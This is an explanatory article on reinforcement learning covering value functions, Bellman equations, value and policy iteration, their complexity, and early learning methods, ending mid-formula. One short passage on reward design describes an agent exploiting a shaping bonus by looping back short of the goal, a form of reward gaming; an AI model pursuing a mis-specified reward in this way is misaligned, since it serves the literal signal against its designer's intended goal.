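# Value functions and policies in reinforcement learning: how an agent tells good states from bad

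## What a policy and a value function are

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by acting and receiving numerical rewards. Unlike in supervised learning, where a training set gives the right answer for every example, the program has to work out from its rewards which actions led to them, often many steps after it took those actions. Most of the subject is organised around the policy, which is the rule by which the program acts, and the value function, which gives the reward the program can expect from each situation onward. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, call the central role of value estimation "arguably the most important thing" learned about the subject in six decades.

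### Agent, environment and state

The learner is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each time step, the agent is in some state and takes an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. This includes a robot's motors and joints, as well as the mechanism that computes the reward, even if that mechanism is inside the robot's casing.

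A state has to describe the situation fully enough that knowing the past would not improve predictions of the future. This requirement, called the Markov property, applies to the description more than to the world. A single photograph of a ball in flight does not meet it, because it doesn't show which way the ball is moving. Programs that see only images therefore often treat the last few frames together as the state. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that this still leaves out anything that happened before those frames.

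Given such states, the formal model is a Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, a discount factor γ (explained below) and the probabilities p(s′, r | s, a) that action a in state s leads to next state s′ with reward r. Control engineers study the same model, but they call the agent a "controller" and the environment a "plant", and they minimise costs instead of maximising rewards.

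A small example is a slippery corridor of five cells in a row: Pit, A, B, C and Goal. The agent starts in A, B or C and has two actions, left and right. Each action moves it one cell in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and one cell in the opposite direction with probability 0.2. The reward is +1 for entering Goal, −1 for entering Pit and 0 for every other step. The discount factor is 0.9. The state is the agent's current cell, because how the agent got there doesn't affect what happens next.

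The corridor is an episodic task, which means it breaks into separate runs, called episodes, that each end in a terminal state, here Pit or Goal. A continuing task, such as regulating a refinery, has no natural end. Some tasks can be set up either way, such as Sutton and Barto's example of a cart that must keep a hinged pole upright. A designer can treat each attempt as an episode and give a reward of +1 for every step without a fall, or treat all the attempts as one endless task and give a reward of −1 for every fall. In both versions the agent does best by keeping the pole up as long as it can, although the returns have opposite signs.

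They model a terminal state as one that leads only to itself and always gives a reward of zero, so that one set of formulas covers both kinds of task. The value of a terminal state is therefore zero, whether it is the Pit or the Goal. The −1 is the reward for the step *into* the Pit, so it lowers the values of the cells from which the agent may fall in, not the value of the Pit itself.

### Returns and discounting

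What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards scaled down:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t, and γ is a number from 0 to 1. In the corridor, a run that goes straight from C to Goal has return 1. A run that slips from C back to B and then takes two more steps to reach Goal has return 0.9² = 0.81.

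*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives several reasons to discount future rewards: the future is uncertain, people and animals seem to prefer rewards sooner, money received early earns interest, and the mathematics is easier. The last reason is especially important in a continuing task. If the task gives a reward of 1 at every step, the plain sum is infinite and can't be used to rank policies, while the discounted sum is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. Murphy makes the first reason precise by showing that discounting by γ amounts to assuming a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step. If every episode is sure to end, γ can be 1.

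The choice of γ also changes what the agent does. Murphy works through a corridor of three cells between two terminal states, where moves always succeed and only one end pays +1. With γ = 0, only the last step into the goal has any value, so the agent has no guidance anywhere else. With γ = 1, both directions from the middle cell are worth 1, because an agent that goes the wrong way can still turn round and reach the goal later. With γ = 0.9, the direct route is worth 0.9 and the detour 0.729, so the agent prefers the shorter route. Sutton and Barto make the same point with an exercise about a maze robot that earns an undiscounted +1 for escaping. The robot never gets faster, because every policy that eventually escapes earns exactly 1.

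So the designer chooses γ, and sometimes an experiment can show which value works best. Reddy and colleagues simulated gliders learning to climb on rising air, in a study Sutton and Barto describe, and found that the altitude gained in an episode rose with γ and peaked at 0.99.

### Policies and their values

A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state. A stochastic policy gives each action a probability in each state, written π(a | s). "Always right" and "always left" are deterministic policies for the corridor, and tossing a coin in every cell is a stochastic one.

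The state value is the expected return from a state when the agent follows π:

Vπ(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

The E stands for an average over all the runs that chance and the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. The action value is the expected return when the agent first takes action a, whatever π would have chosen, and follows π afterwards:

Qπ(s, a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

The difference between the two is the advantage:

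Advπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s)

*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the advantage of an action a as the expected gain from taking it "instead of following the policy". A state's value is the average of its action values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action, so the advantages average to zero under the same weighting. A positive advantage means that the action's value is higher than the policy's average in that state.

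Finally, the optimal values are the highest that any policy can reach:

V∗(s) = max over π of Vπ(s)  and  Q∗(s, a) = max over π of Qπ(s, a)

A finite Markov decision process always has a policy that reaches all these maxima at once, and at least one such policy is deterministic. These policies are called optimal because their value is at least as high as any other policy's in *every* state. Not every pair of policies can be ranked this way, since each may be better in some states. There may be several optimal policies, but they share the same V∗ and Q∗. An agent that has Q∗ can act well without a model of the environment by taking the action with the highest Q∗ value in its current state, which makes its policy greedy.

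*Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) notes that "value function" in control theory means the optimal value function, whereas in reinforcement learning every policy has a value function, including very bad policies.

### The Bellman equation for a fixed policy

The definition of V averages over endless sums, which looks hopeless to compute. The way out is that the return contains itself. Everything after the first reward is just the next step's return, discounted once: Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. Taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

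Vπ(s) = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁ | Sₜ = s] = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γVπ(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s]

The second equality relies on the Markov property. Once the agent is in the next state, its expected return depends on that state alone, so Vπ(Sₜ₊₁) can stand in for Gₜ₊₁. Written out with the probabilities, the equation is:

Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′,ᵣ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γVπ(s′)]

(In the corresponding equation for V∗, the Bellman optimality equation, a maximum over actions replaces the average over the policy's actions.)

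For "always right" in the corridor this comes to three equations. A move right has weight 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 on the next cell's value, a slip to the left has weight 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the terminal cells contribute only their entry rewards:

V(A) = −0.2 + 0.72 V(B)

V(B) = 0.18 V(A) + 0.72 V(C)

V(C) = 0.8 + 0.18 V(B)

Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives V(B) = 0.54 + 0.2592 V(B), so V(B) = 0.54 / 0.7408 ≈ 0.729. The other two values follow from V(B). We can check the equation for V(B) by following the agent for two moves from B. With probability 0.64 it has reached Goal, for a return of 0.9, and with probability 0.04 it has fallen into the Pit, for a return of −0.9. With the remaining probability of 0.32 it is back in B, where the value V(B) is discounted by 0.81 because two steps have passed. Weighting these returns by their probabilities gives V(B) = 0.576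 − 0.036 + 0.32 × 0.81 × V(B), which is the same equation.

"Always left" is the mirror image, with the cells reversed and the signs flipped:

| Cell | Value under "always right" | Value under "always left" |
|---|---|---|
| Pit (terminal) | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.325 | −0.931 |
| B | 0.729 | −0.729 |
| C | 0.931 | −0.325 |
| Goal (terminal) | 0 | 0 |

The same method works for any finite number of states. Murphy writes the equations as v = r + γTv, where v lists the values, r lists the expected next rewards, and T gives the probabilities of moving between states under the policy. The solution is v = (I − γT)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. It exists and is unique if γ is below 1 or the policy is certain to reach a terminal state from every state.

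### Good and bad relative to what?

Cell A is worth 0.325 in one column of the table and −0.931 in the other. Only the policy differs between the two columns. The floor and the slipping are the same, and the Pit is one step away in both cases. Cell C is right next to the Goal, yet its value under "always left" is −0.325. Someone who took that number for a fact about the cell, regardless of policy, would avoid the best place in the corridor.

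Sutton and Barto give a more extreme example from golf, where each stroke earns a reward of −1, so a state's value is minus the number of strokes still to play. For a golfer who uses only a putter, the tee has a value of −6 and a sand trap has a value of minus infinity, since no putt gets the ball out. With the best choice of clubs, the tee has a value of −3.

Holding the policy fixed is not enough to pin a value down either. Keep "always right" and γ = 0.9, but let the Pit cost 10 instead of 1. The value of A drops from 0.325 to −1.790, although an agent that starts there falls in exactly as often as before, about one time in four. Or restore the old rewards and vary γ. At γ = 0 the agent in A counts only its next step, and A is worth −0.2. As γ rises the distant Goal begins to count, the value crosses zero at about γ = 0.61, and at γ = 1 it is 0.506. A state is good or bad only relative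 to a policy, a reward and a discount factor, so a bare statement that "this state has value −0.2" is incomplete. (What a negative or zero value reveals about danger is a further question, and a harder one.)

Sutton and Barto make this dependence explicit in their general value function, which is defined by a policy, a discounting rule that may vary from state to state, and a signal to add up. The signal could be something other than reward, such as a sensor reading. The function is then just a forecast, and they concede that "value" is perhaps the wrong word for it.

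### Reward and value

People new to the field often confuse reward with value, and Bista (2026) lists this first among the practical pitfalls in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Reward comes immediately from the environment, while value is the expected long-run reward and must be computed or estimated. In the corridor, a step from B to C earns no reward, but under the "always right" policy it takes the agent to the cell with the highest value.

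A five-by-five grid in Sutton and Barto shows how much a state's value can differ from its immediate reward. Every move from one special cell gives a reward of +10 and takes the agent to the bottom edge, and every move from a second special cell gives +5 and takes it to the middle. Bumping into the outer wall gives −1. For an agent that moves at random, with γ = 0.9, the first cell has a value of only 8.8, less than its reward, because the agent lands where it is likely to hit the wall. The second has a value of 5.3, more than its reward, because from the middle the agent has a fair chance of reaching a special cell again. Under an optimal policy, the first cell's value rises to 24.4, and the value of the worst corner rises from −2.0 to 11.7.

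Reward is still more basic than value, since without rewards there would be nothing to predict. But value should guide the choice of action. In the textbook's phrase, we seek "states of highest value, not highest reward", because these bring the most reward over the long run.

### Evaluating a policy and improving it

Policy evaluation means computing V or Q for a given policy. It doesn't change how the agent acts. An agent following the "always left" policy from the table above would keep walking into the Pit, however accurate the values in its column were. Policy improvement means using the values to change the policy. According to *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, some form of these two procedures is at the core of most reinforcement learning algorithms.

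The corridor shows how the second uses the first. Suppose the agent follows "always left" but considers going right just once, in C. The action value is 0.8 + 0.18 × (−0.729) = 0.669 and the state value is −0.325, so the advantage is 0.994. The advantage of going right is 0.327 in B and 0.206 in A. All three are positive, so the greedy choice in every cell is to go right, which gives the policy "always right". Under that policy, going left has a negative advantage in every cell (−0.994 in A, −0.327 in B, −0.206 in C), so the greedy choice stays the same. "Always right" is the optimal policy here, and its column in the table is V∗.

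### A value is only as sound as its reward

These calculations do not show whether the rewards express what anybody wants. The framework rests on the reward hypothesis, which Sutton and Barto credit to the computer scientist Michael Littman. It holds that all we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward signal. Murphy is more guarded, and remarks that its truth depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Even someone who accepts the hypothesis still has to find a reward that expresses the intended goal.

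The usual mistake is to reward progress as well as success. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces but lose the game. Suppose the designer of the corridor, hoping to draw the agent away from the Pit, adds a bonus of 0.5 each time it enters B. The value of B is then 0.923 under "always right", but 1.330 under a policy that turns back at C, one step short of the Goal, to enter B again. That policy also has higher values in A and C. These values are correct for the reward the designer specified, but starting from B, the policy that turns back ends in the Pit 20% of the time, compared with about 6% for "always right".

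Sutton and Barto advise designers to put such hints into the agent's initial value estimates and leave the reward alone. But they accept that the reward can sometimes differ from the designer's goal. An agent with little computing power, information or time to learn may be unable to reach that goal whatever the reward. In experiments by Singh, Lewis and Barto, and by Sorg and colleagues, such agents sometimes came closer to the designer's goal when they pursued a different one. The textbook uses taste as an example from nature. Animals cannot measure the nutritional value of most foods, so they evolved a liking for certain flavours, which serves them well until the food supply changes.

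## The 1950s: computing values when the model is known

The corridor has three cells in which the agent must choose between two actions, so it has eight deterministic policies. We could find the best one by computing the values of all eight. But twenty such cells would give more than a million policies, and a hundred would give more than 10³⁰. In the 1950s, Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, which avoids this search, and he described it in a 1957 book of that name. Ronald Howard added another method in *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960). Both methods assume that the designer knows the model, meaning every transition probability and every reward, so a computer can find the values before the agent acts.

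### The principle of optimality

Bellman started from what he called the principle of optimality. Whatever the first state and the first decision, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal from the state that the first decision leads to. If a policy moves right from B into C and then acts suboptimally, it can't be optimal from B, because better decisions from C onward would raise the expected return from C and therefore from B.

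The argument holds only if the return is a sum of rewards and the state has the Markov property. It fails for a card player who only wants the best chance of leaving with at least £100, because the right way to play a hand then depends on whether the player already has £95 or £20. It holds again if the state includes the money won so far.

The principle reduces a choice among whole policies to a choice among single actions, provided the values of the next states are available. Written as a formula, it is the Bellman optimality equation:

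V∗(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′,ᵣ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γV∗(s′)]

The version for action values puts the maximum inside the sum:

Q∗(s, a) = Σₛ′,ᵣ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γ maxₐ′ Q∗(s′, a′)]

In the corridor, the equation for C is V∗(C) = max(0.8 + 0.18 V∗(B), 0.2 + 0.72 V∗(B)), where the first entry is the value of going right and the second is the value of going left. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation is linear, and inverting a matrix solves it. The maximum makes the optimality equation non-linear, so it needs a different method.

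### Value iteration

Value iteration treats the equation as an instruction and applies it over and over:

1. Give every state a starting value, for instance zero. Terminal states keep the value zero throughout.
2. For each state and each action, compute the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state, using the current table of values.
3. Make the largest of these numbers the state's new value. One pass over all the states is a sweep.
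4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the largest change in a sweep falls below some tolerance, then take the greedy policy for the final table.

As a formula, with k counting the sweeps:

Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′,ᵣ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γVₖ(s′)]

Starting from zero, the corridor gives these numbers:

| Sweep | A | B | C | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.931 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.729 |
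| 2 | −0.2 | 0.54 | 0.8 | 0.525 |
| 3 | 0.189 | 0.54 | 0.897 | 0.189 |
| 4 | 0.189 | 0.680 | 0.897 | 0.136 |
| 8 | 0.316 | 0.726 | 0.929 | 0.009 |
| Limit | 0.325 | 0.729 | 0.931 | 0 |

After k sweeps starting from zero, each value in the table is the best expected return the agent could collect from that state with only k steps left. A has a value of −0.2 after one sweep because an agent with one step left can't reach Goal from there but may slip into the Pit. The same is true with two steps left. With three steps left, the agent can reach Goal, and the value of A becomes positive.

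The policy stops changing well before the values do. After the first sweep, the greedy action is already "right" in all three cells, although the value of B is still off by 0.729.

### Why the sweeps converge

Take any two tables of values, U and V, and let d be the largest difference between them in any state. Apply one sweep to each, and call the results U′ and V′. For a given state and action, the expected rewards are the same in both calculations and cancel. What remains is γ times a weighted average of differences between U and V, which cannot exceed γd. Taking the maximum over actions doesn't enlarge the gap either: if two lists of numbers differ by at most γd in every entry, their largest entries also differ by at most γd. Hence

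max over s of |U′(s) − V′(s)| ≤ γ · max over s of |U(s) − V(s)|

Mathematicians call an operation with this property a contraction when γ is below 1. If V is V∗, a sweep leaves it unchanged because V∗ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, so each sweep multiplies the distance between U and V∗ by at most γ. After k sweeps, the error is at most γᵏ times the initial error. By the same inequality, V∗ is the only solution, because two solutions at distance d would satisfy d ≤ γd, which forces d to be zero.

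The starting table therefore affects only how long the method takes. An initial error of at most 1 is guaranteed to fall below 0.01 within 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9, 459 at γ = 0.99 and 4,603 at γ = 0.999. The corridor takes only eight sweeps at γ = 0.9 because many of its moves end the episode, and terminal states contribute no error.

Computing the error exactly requires V∗, which is unknown in practice, but the contraction also gives a stopping rule. If the last sweep changed no value by more than δ, the new table is within γδ/(1 − γ) of V∗, which is 9δ when γ = 0.9.

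### Policy iteration

Howard's method keeps a complete policy at every stage and improves it:

1. Start with any policy π.
2. Evaluate it, by solving the linear Bellman equation for Vπ.
3. In every state, compute Qπ(s, a) for each action and switch to the action with the highest value. If the current action ties for the highest value, keep it.
4. If no action changed, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2 with the new policy.

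Suppose the agent in the corridor starts by tossing a coin in every cell to choose between left and right. By symmetry, B is worth 0. From A, half the moves end in the Pit and half lead to B, so A is worth −0.5. Likewise, C is worth 0.5. Given these values, going right is worth −0.2 in A, 0.27 in B and 0.8 in C, while going left is worth −0.8, −0.27 and 0.2. Right is better in every cell, so the first improvement changes the policy to "always right". A second evaluation gives A, B and C values of 0.325, 0.729 and 0.931. Right is still the better action in every cell, so the method stops.

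The policy improvement theorem guarantees that step 3 cannot make the policy worse in any state. If Qπ(s, π′(s)) ≥ Vπ(s) in every state, where π′(s) is the action that the new policy π′ takes in s, then Vπ′(s) ≥ Vπ(s) in every state. This requires proof because Qπ(s, a) assumes that the agent departs from π once and then returns to it, whereas π′ can depart from π in every state.

The proof switches from π to π′ one step at a time. In the following lines, the agent starts in s at time t and takes its actions from π′:

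Vπ(s) ≤ Qπ(s, π′(s))

= E[Rₜ₊₁ + γVπ(Sₜ₊₁)]

≤ E[Rₜ₊₁ + γQπ(Sₜ₊₁, π′(Sₜ₊₁))]

= E[Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Vπ(Sₜ₊₂)]

Both inequalities follow from the theorem's assumption, applied first in s and then in the next state. Repeating the step k times leaves k rewards earned under π′, plus a remainder γᵏVπ(Sₜ₊ₖ). The remainder vanishes as k grows because γ is below 1 and the values are bounded. The rewards then add up to Vπ′(s), which completes the proof.

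The one-step comparison can understate the gain, as it does in cell A. Going right once and then tossing coins is worth −0.2 there, compared with −0.5 for tossing coins at every step. Going right at every step is worth 0.325.

The theorem also explains why the method ends at an optimal policy. If some state has a better action, the new policy's value in that state is strictly higher, so the method never returns to an earlier policy. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, so the method must eventually reach one it can't improve. For that policy, Vπ(s) equals the maximum of Qπ(s, a) in every state. This is the Bellman optimality equation, and V∗ is its only solution, so the policy is optimal.

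### Generalized policy iteration

Policy iteration evaluates each policy exactly before improving it, but an approximate evaluation is often enough. Instead of solving the linear equations, a programmer can run a few sweeps of the fixed-policy Bellman equation, starting from the previous values. With only one sweep per improvement, this method is value iteration. For the coin-tossing policy, one sweep from zero happens to give the exact values because B is worth 0.

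Value iteration also converges under any order of updates, as long as every state keeps being updated. In the table above, each sweep used only values from the sweep before. If the computer instead updates C first, then B, then A, and uses each new value immediately, C becomes 0.8, B becomes 0.576 and A becomes 0.215. The largest error after this one sweep is 0.153, smaller than after three of the original sweeps, because the Goal affects every value along the corridor in a single sweep.

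Sutton and Barto call the whole family generalized policy iteration. One process moves the values towards those of the current policy, while another makes the policy greedy with respect to the current values. Changing the policy changes the values it should have, and updating the values may change which actions are greedy. Both processes stop making changes only when the policy is greedy with respect to its own values, and such a policy is optimal. Most learning methods of later decades also fit this description, but use estimates from experience in place of exact sums.

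### How much work the methods take

One sweep of value iteration considers every state, every action and every possible next state. With n states and m actions in each, that takes on the order of mn² operations. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, put the improvement step of policy iteration at the same figure and the evaluation step at n³. With 1,000 states and ten actions, one round of policy iteration costs about as much as a hundred sweeps. (If each action can lead to only a few states, as in the corridor, a sweep is far cheaper than mn².)

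In return, policy iteration needs fewer rounds. The proof above shows that Vπ′(s) is at least the maximum of Qπ(s, a) over actions, which is the value that a sweep of value iteration would compute from Vπ. Each round therefore improves the values at least as much as a sweep would. Mansour and Singh (1999) point out in *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration* that the number of sweeps in value iteration is therefore an upper limit on the number of rounds.

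The difference is largest when two actions are nearly tied. For example, an agent might have to choose between taking a reward of 9.99 and stopping, or entering a loop that gives a reward of 1 on every step forever, including the step that enters it. At γ = 0.9 the loop is worth 10. Value iteration starting from zero estimates this value as 10(1 − 0.9ᵏ) after k sweeps, so the greedy choice is wrong until sweep 66. If the reward for stopping is 9.9999, the choice is wrong until sweep 110. Policy iteration computes the loop's value exactly in its first evaluation and switches to the loop immediately, however small the gap between the two actions.

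Computer scientists look for strongly polynomial algorithms to avoid this dependence on the digits of the rewards. *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2026) defines the term for linear programs. The number of basic arithmetic operations and comparisons may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, however many digits the numbers have, and the memory must stay polynomial too.

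Yinyu Ye proved in 2011 that policy iteration meets this standard if the discount factor is fixed. Zhong and Ye (2026) take up this result in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*. A short argument shows how such a bound arises. Define the shortfall of an action as V∗(s) − Q∗(s, a), the loss from taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. Let D be the largest shortfall among the actions of the current policy. The policy loses at most D at every step, so its values are at most D/(1 − γ) below V∗. After k rounds, by the comparison with value iteration, the remaining loss is at most γᵏD/(1 − γ). Once γᵏ is smaller than 1 − γ, this is less than D. A policy that still used the action with shortfall D would lose at least D in that state, so no policy from that round on uses it.

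At γ = 0.9 this takes 22 rounds. There are at most n(m − 1) wrong actions to eliminate, so 22n(m − 1) rounds always suffice. For the corridor the bound is 66 rounds, which is poor for a problem with only eight deterministic policies. But the bound grows in proportion to the number of states, while the number of policies grows exponentially.

### The worst cases

The weak point of this bound is its γ-dependent factor, which grows roughly like 1/(1 − γ). Without a fixed discount factor, the known upper bounds are close to the trivial bound of mⁿ, the number of policies. Mansour and Singh were the first to improve on the trivial bound. *Improved bound on the worst case complexity of Policy Iteration* (Hollanders, Gerencsér and colleagues, 2014) lowered Mansour and Singh's bound to about m/(m − 1) · mⁿ/n, which is still exponential.

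For a long time nobody knew whether Howard's method could take exponentially many rounds. Mary Melekopoglou and Anne Condon had built examples on which simple variants that change one state's action at a time are this slow. For the full method, which changes all states' actions at once, the best lower bound was only n + 6 rounds. In *Exponential Lower Bounds For Policy Iteration*, Fearnley (2010) adapted an example Oliver Friedmann had devised for two-player games and showed that the full method can also take exponentially many rounds when the agent maximises total or average reward. Hollanders and colleagues extended the result to discounted rewards in 2012.

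These examples all used chance, and many researchers hoped that deterministic problems, where every action has one certain outcome, would be easier. In *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2025), Asadi and colleagues could show only that the number of rounds may grow almost in proportion to the length of the problem's description. Zhong and Ye settled the question in September 2026 by building deterministic problems with at most two actions per state on which Howard's method needs exponentially many rounds.

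Their construction makes policy iteration count in binary. The actions in certain states represent the digits of a number, and the rewards make flipping a digit from 0 to 1 attractive only when all the lower digits are 1. With d digits, the method works through all 2ᵈ numbers before it stops. This is consistent with Ye's earlier bound, which is itself exponential here because the discount factor is within 4⁻ⁿ of 1. The slowdown doesn't require huge rewards, since the number of rounds still grows faster than any polynomial in a variant where every reward is a whole number from 0 to 88.

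Dantzig's rule, which comes from linear programming, is fast on the same problems. It changes only the one action with the largest advantage in any state, then evaluates the policy again. Ian Post and Ye proved in 2015 that it is strongly polynomial for deterministic problems at any discount factor. Zhong and Ye call the difference the "price" of algorithmic anarchy, since Howard's method chooses the best action for each state without accounting for the simultaneous changes in other states.

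Markov decision processes are still tractable, because V∗ is also the solution of a linear program: minimise the sum of all V(s), subject to V(s) ≥ Σₛ′,ᵣ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γV(s′)] for every state and action. Linear programs have had polynomial algorithms since 1979, but the number of operations grows with the number of digits in the data, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. On 20 October 2026 Dadush and colleagues still called a strongly polynomial algorithm for all linear programs an outstanding open question. Five weeks later OpenAI published one, as Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. The program above has one variable per state and one constraint per state and action, so the new algorithm solves discounted decision processes in a number of operations that no longer depends on γ. Kalai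 also lists a polynomial algorithm for the two-player version, zero-sum stochastic games in which both players see everything.

OpenAI refuted the polynomial Hirsch conjecture at the same time. According to Huiberts, this rules out a polynomial simplex method for general linear programs, at least for the textbook method that moves from corner to corner of the feasible region. For decision processes, the corners are policies, and neighbouring corners differ in one state's action. Any two policies are therefore at most n moves apart, where n is the number of states. Since a short route to the optimum always exists, the refutation doesn't rule out a fast rule for finding it.

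The exponential examples are also a poor guide to how policy iteration performs on ordinary problems. Hollanders and colleagues, who proved some of these bounds, note that policy iteration and similar methods are usually the most efficient in practice.

### A known model and a table of states

Every formula in this section uses p(s′, r | s, a), and no step checks those probabilities against what actually happens. Suppose the corridor's floor is so bad that moves succeed with probability 0.4, not 0.8 as the designer believes. Value iteration on the old model still produces the policy "always right" and gives B a value of 0.729. On the real floor, that policy is worth −0.295 from B, while "always left" would be worth 0.295.

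One remedy is to give a range for each probability and plan for the worst case within those ranges. This is called a robust Markov decision process. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026) proves a result like Ye's for a class of these problems, again for a fixed discount factor. But someone still has to supply the ranges, and for a robot on unfamiliar ground or a program facing an unknown opponent, the agent's own experience may be the only basis for them.

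The number of states is the other obstacle. Even when a method's running time is polynomial in n, n itself can be too large. A state usually consists of several quantities, and each new quantity multiplies the number of combinations. Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. A robot arm with six joints, each described by an angle and a speed, has twelve such quantities. If the designer divides each into 100 levels, the arm has 10²⁴ states, and a computer that updated a billion of them per second would need about 32 million years for one sweep. With ten levels each, the table shrinks to 10¹² entries, but it then represents the angle of a freely turning joint only to within 36 degrees.

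## 1959 to 1988: learning values from experience

An agent without a model can still estimate values from what happens when it acts. An early program that learned this way played checkers (draughts) on an IBM 704 computer. Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) described how the program moved the score of a board position towards the score of a position reached later in the game. Over the next three decades, this idea grew into temporal-difference learning, which most value-learning methods still use.

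### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel knew the rules of checkers, but the game has too many positions to search completely. He estimated that exploring every path through a game would take about 10²¹ centuries, even at three moves per nanosecond. His program therefore looked only a few moves ahead and scored the positions it found there with a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in pieces and the freedom to move. It then worked backwards from these scores to a "backed-up" score for the current position, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply with the lowest score for the program.

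To learn, the program compared this backed-up score with the score it had saved for its previous position. Samuel called the difference delta. A positive delta meant the earlier score was probably too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had raised that score and less to those that had lowered it. A negative delta had the opposite effect. Samuel wanted the score of the current position to match the score at the end of the most likely line of play.

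Samuel's checkers program trained by playing against a copy of itself. One player, Alpha, adjusted its weights after every move, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed during each game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha had failed to win three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to force it out of a bad set of weights. After 28 games, human opponents described the program as a better-than-average player, although Samuel found its learning "quite erratic and none too stable".

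Part of the trouble was that nothing tied the scores to winning. If every position has the same score, delta is always zero and the program has nothing to correct. Samuel remarked that the program might end up counting the squares on the board, and he therefore fixed the weight of the piece advantage. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, pointed out that the adjustable terms could still cancel the fixed one. He suggested that resetting the largest weight may have helped by moving the program away from scores that had little to do with winning. The corridor avoids this problem because all its other values depend on the rewards for entering Goal and Pit.

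Samuel also tried a version that memorised about 53,000 positions with their scores. He reduced each score slightly every time the program passed it back one move. This made the program favour quick wins and slow defeats, much as a discount factor would.

### Monte Carlo estimation

The most direct way to learn a value is to average the returns that follow each visit to a state. Researchers call this Monte Carlo estimation, after the casino, because it relies on random samples. When an episode ends, the program updates every state the agent visited:

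V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Gₜ − V(Sₜ)]

The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the observed return. If α is 1 on the first visit to a state, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on, the estimate equals the average of the returns so far.

The method needs neither transition probabilities nor the Markov property, because it uses only the total reward from the visit to the end of the episode. But the agent has to wait for the episode to end, which rules out continuing tasks. The returns can also vary widely. Under "always right", the returns from B in the corridor average 0.729, with a standard deviation of about 0.41. After 100 episodes from B, the typical error of the average is still 0.04, and halving it takes four times as many episodes.

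### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, doesn't wait for the return. After a single step, the agent knows the reward Rₜ₊₁ and the next state Sₜ₊₁, and it uses its current estimate of that state's value in place of the rewards still to come:

δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + αδₜ

The quantity δₜ, called the temporal-difference error, is positive when a step turns out better than the agent estimated and negative when it turns out worse. Updating one estimate using another is called bootstrapping. Value iteration also bootstraps, but it uses every possible next state, whereas TD learning uses only the one that occurred. If the estimates equal Vπ, the errors average to zero in every state, by the Bellman equation.

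Sutton explains the idea with a weather forecaster who predicts on each day of the week whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A TD method immediately raises the forecast for days like Monday. A method that learns from outcomes does nothing until Saturday, then raises or lowers the forecast depending on whether it rained.

### One episode by both methods

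In one unlucky episode in the corridor, the agent follows "always right" from C but slips three times in a row, moving through B and A into the Pit. This happens once in 125 episodes that start from C. The returns are −0.81 from C, −0.9 from B and −1 from A. The following table gives the change in each estimate with α = 0.1, first for an agent whose estimates are all zero and then for one whose estimates are exact.

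| Starting estimates | Cell | Monte Carlo change | TD change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | C | −0.081 | 0 |
| All zero | B | −0.090 | 0 |
| All zero | A | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| Exact | C | −0.174 | −0.028 |
| Exact | B | −0.163 | −0.044 |
| Exact | A | −0.132 | −0.132 |

If all estimates start at zero, Monte Carlo estimation changes the estimates for all three cells, while TD learning changes only A's. The steps from C to B and from B to A earned no reward and led to cells with an estimated value of zero, so their TD errors were zero. The Pit will affect B's estimate only when the agent next moves from B to A.

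When the value estimates are already exact, any change adds error, and here TD learning adds less than Monte Carlo estimation. TD learning lowers the estimated value of C from 0.931 to 0.904 because the agent slipped into B, which is worth less than C. Monte Carlo estimation lowers it to 0.757 because it also counts the two later slips against C.

### TD(λ), a blend of the two

The two methods are closer than they look. The Monte Carlo error is a sum of TD errors:

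Gₜ − V(Sₜ) = δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + γ²δₜ₊₂ + …

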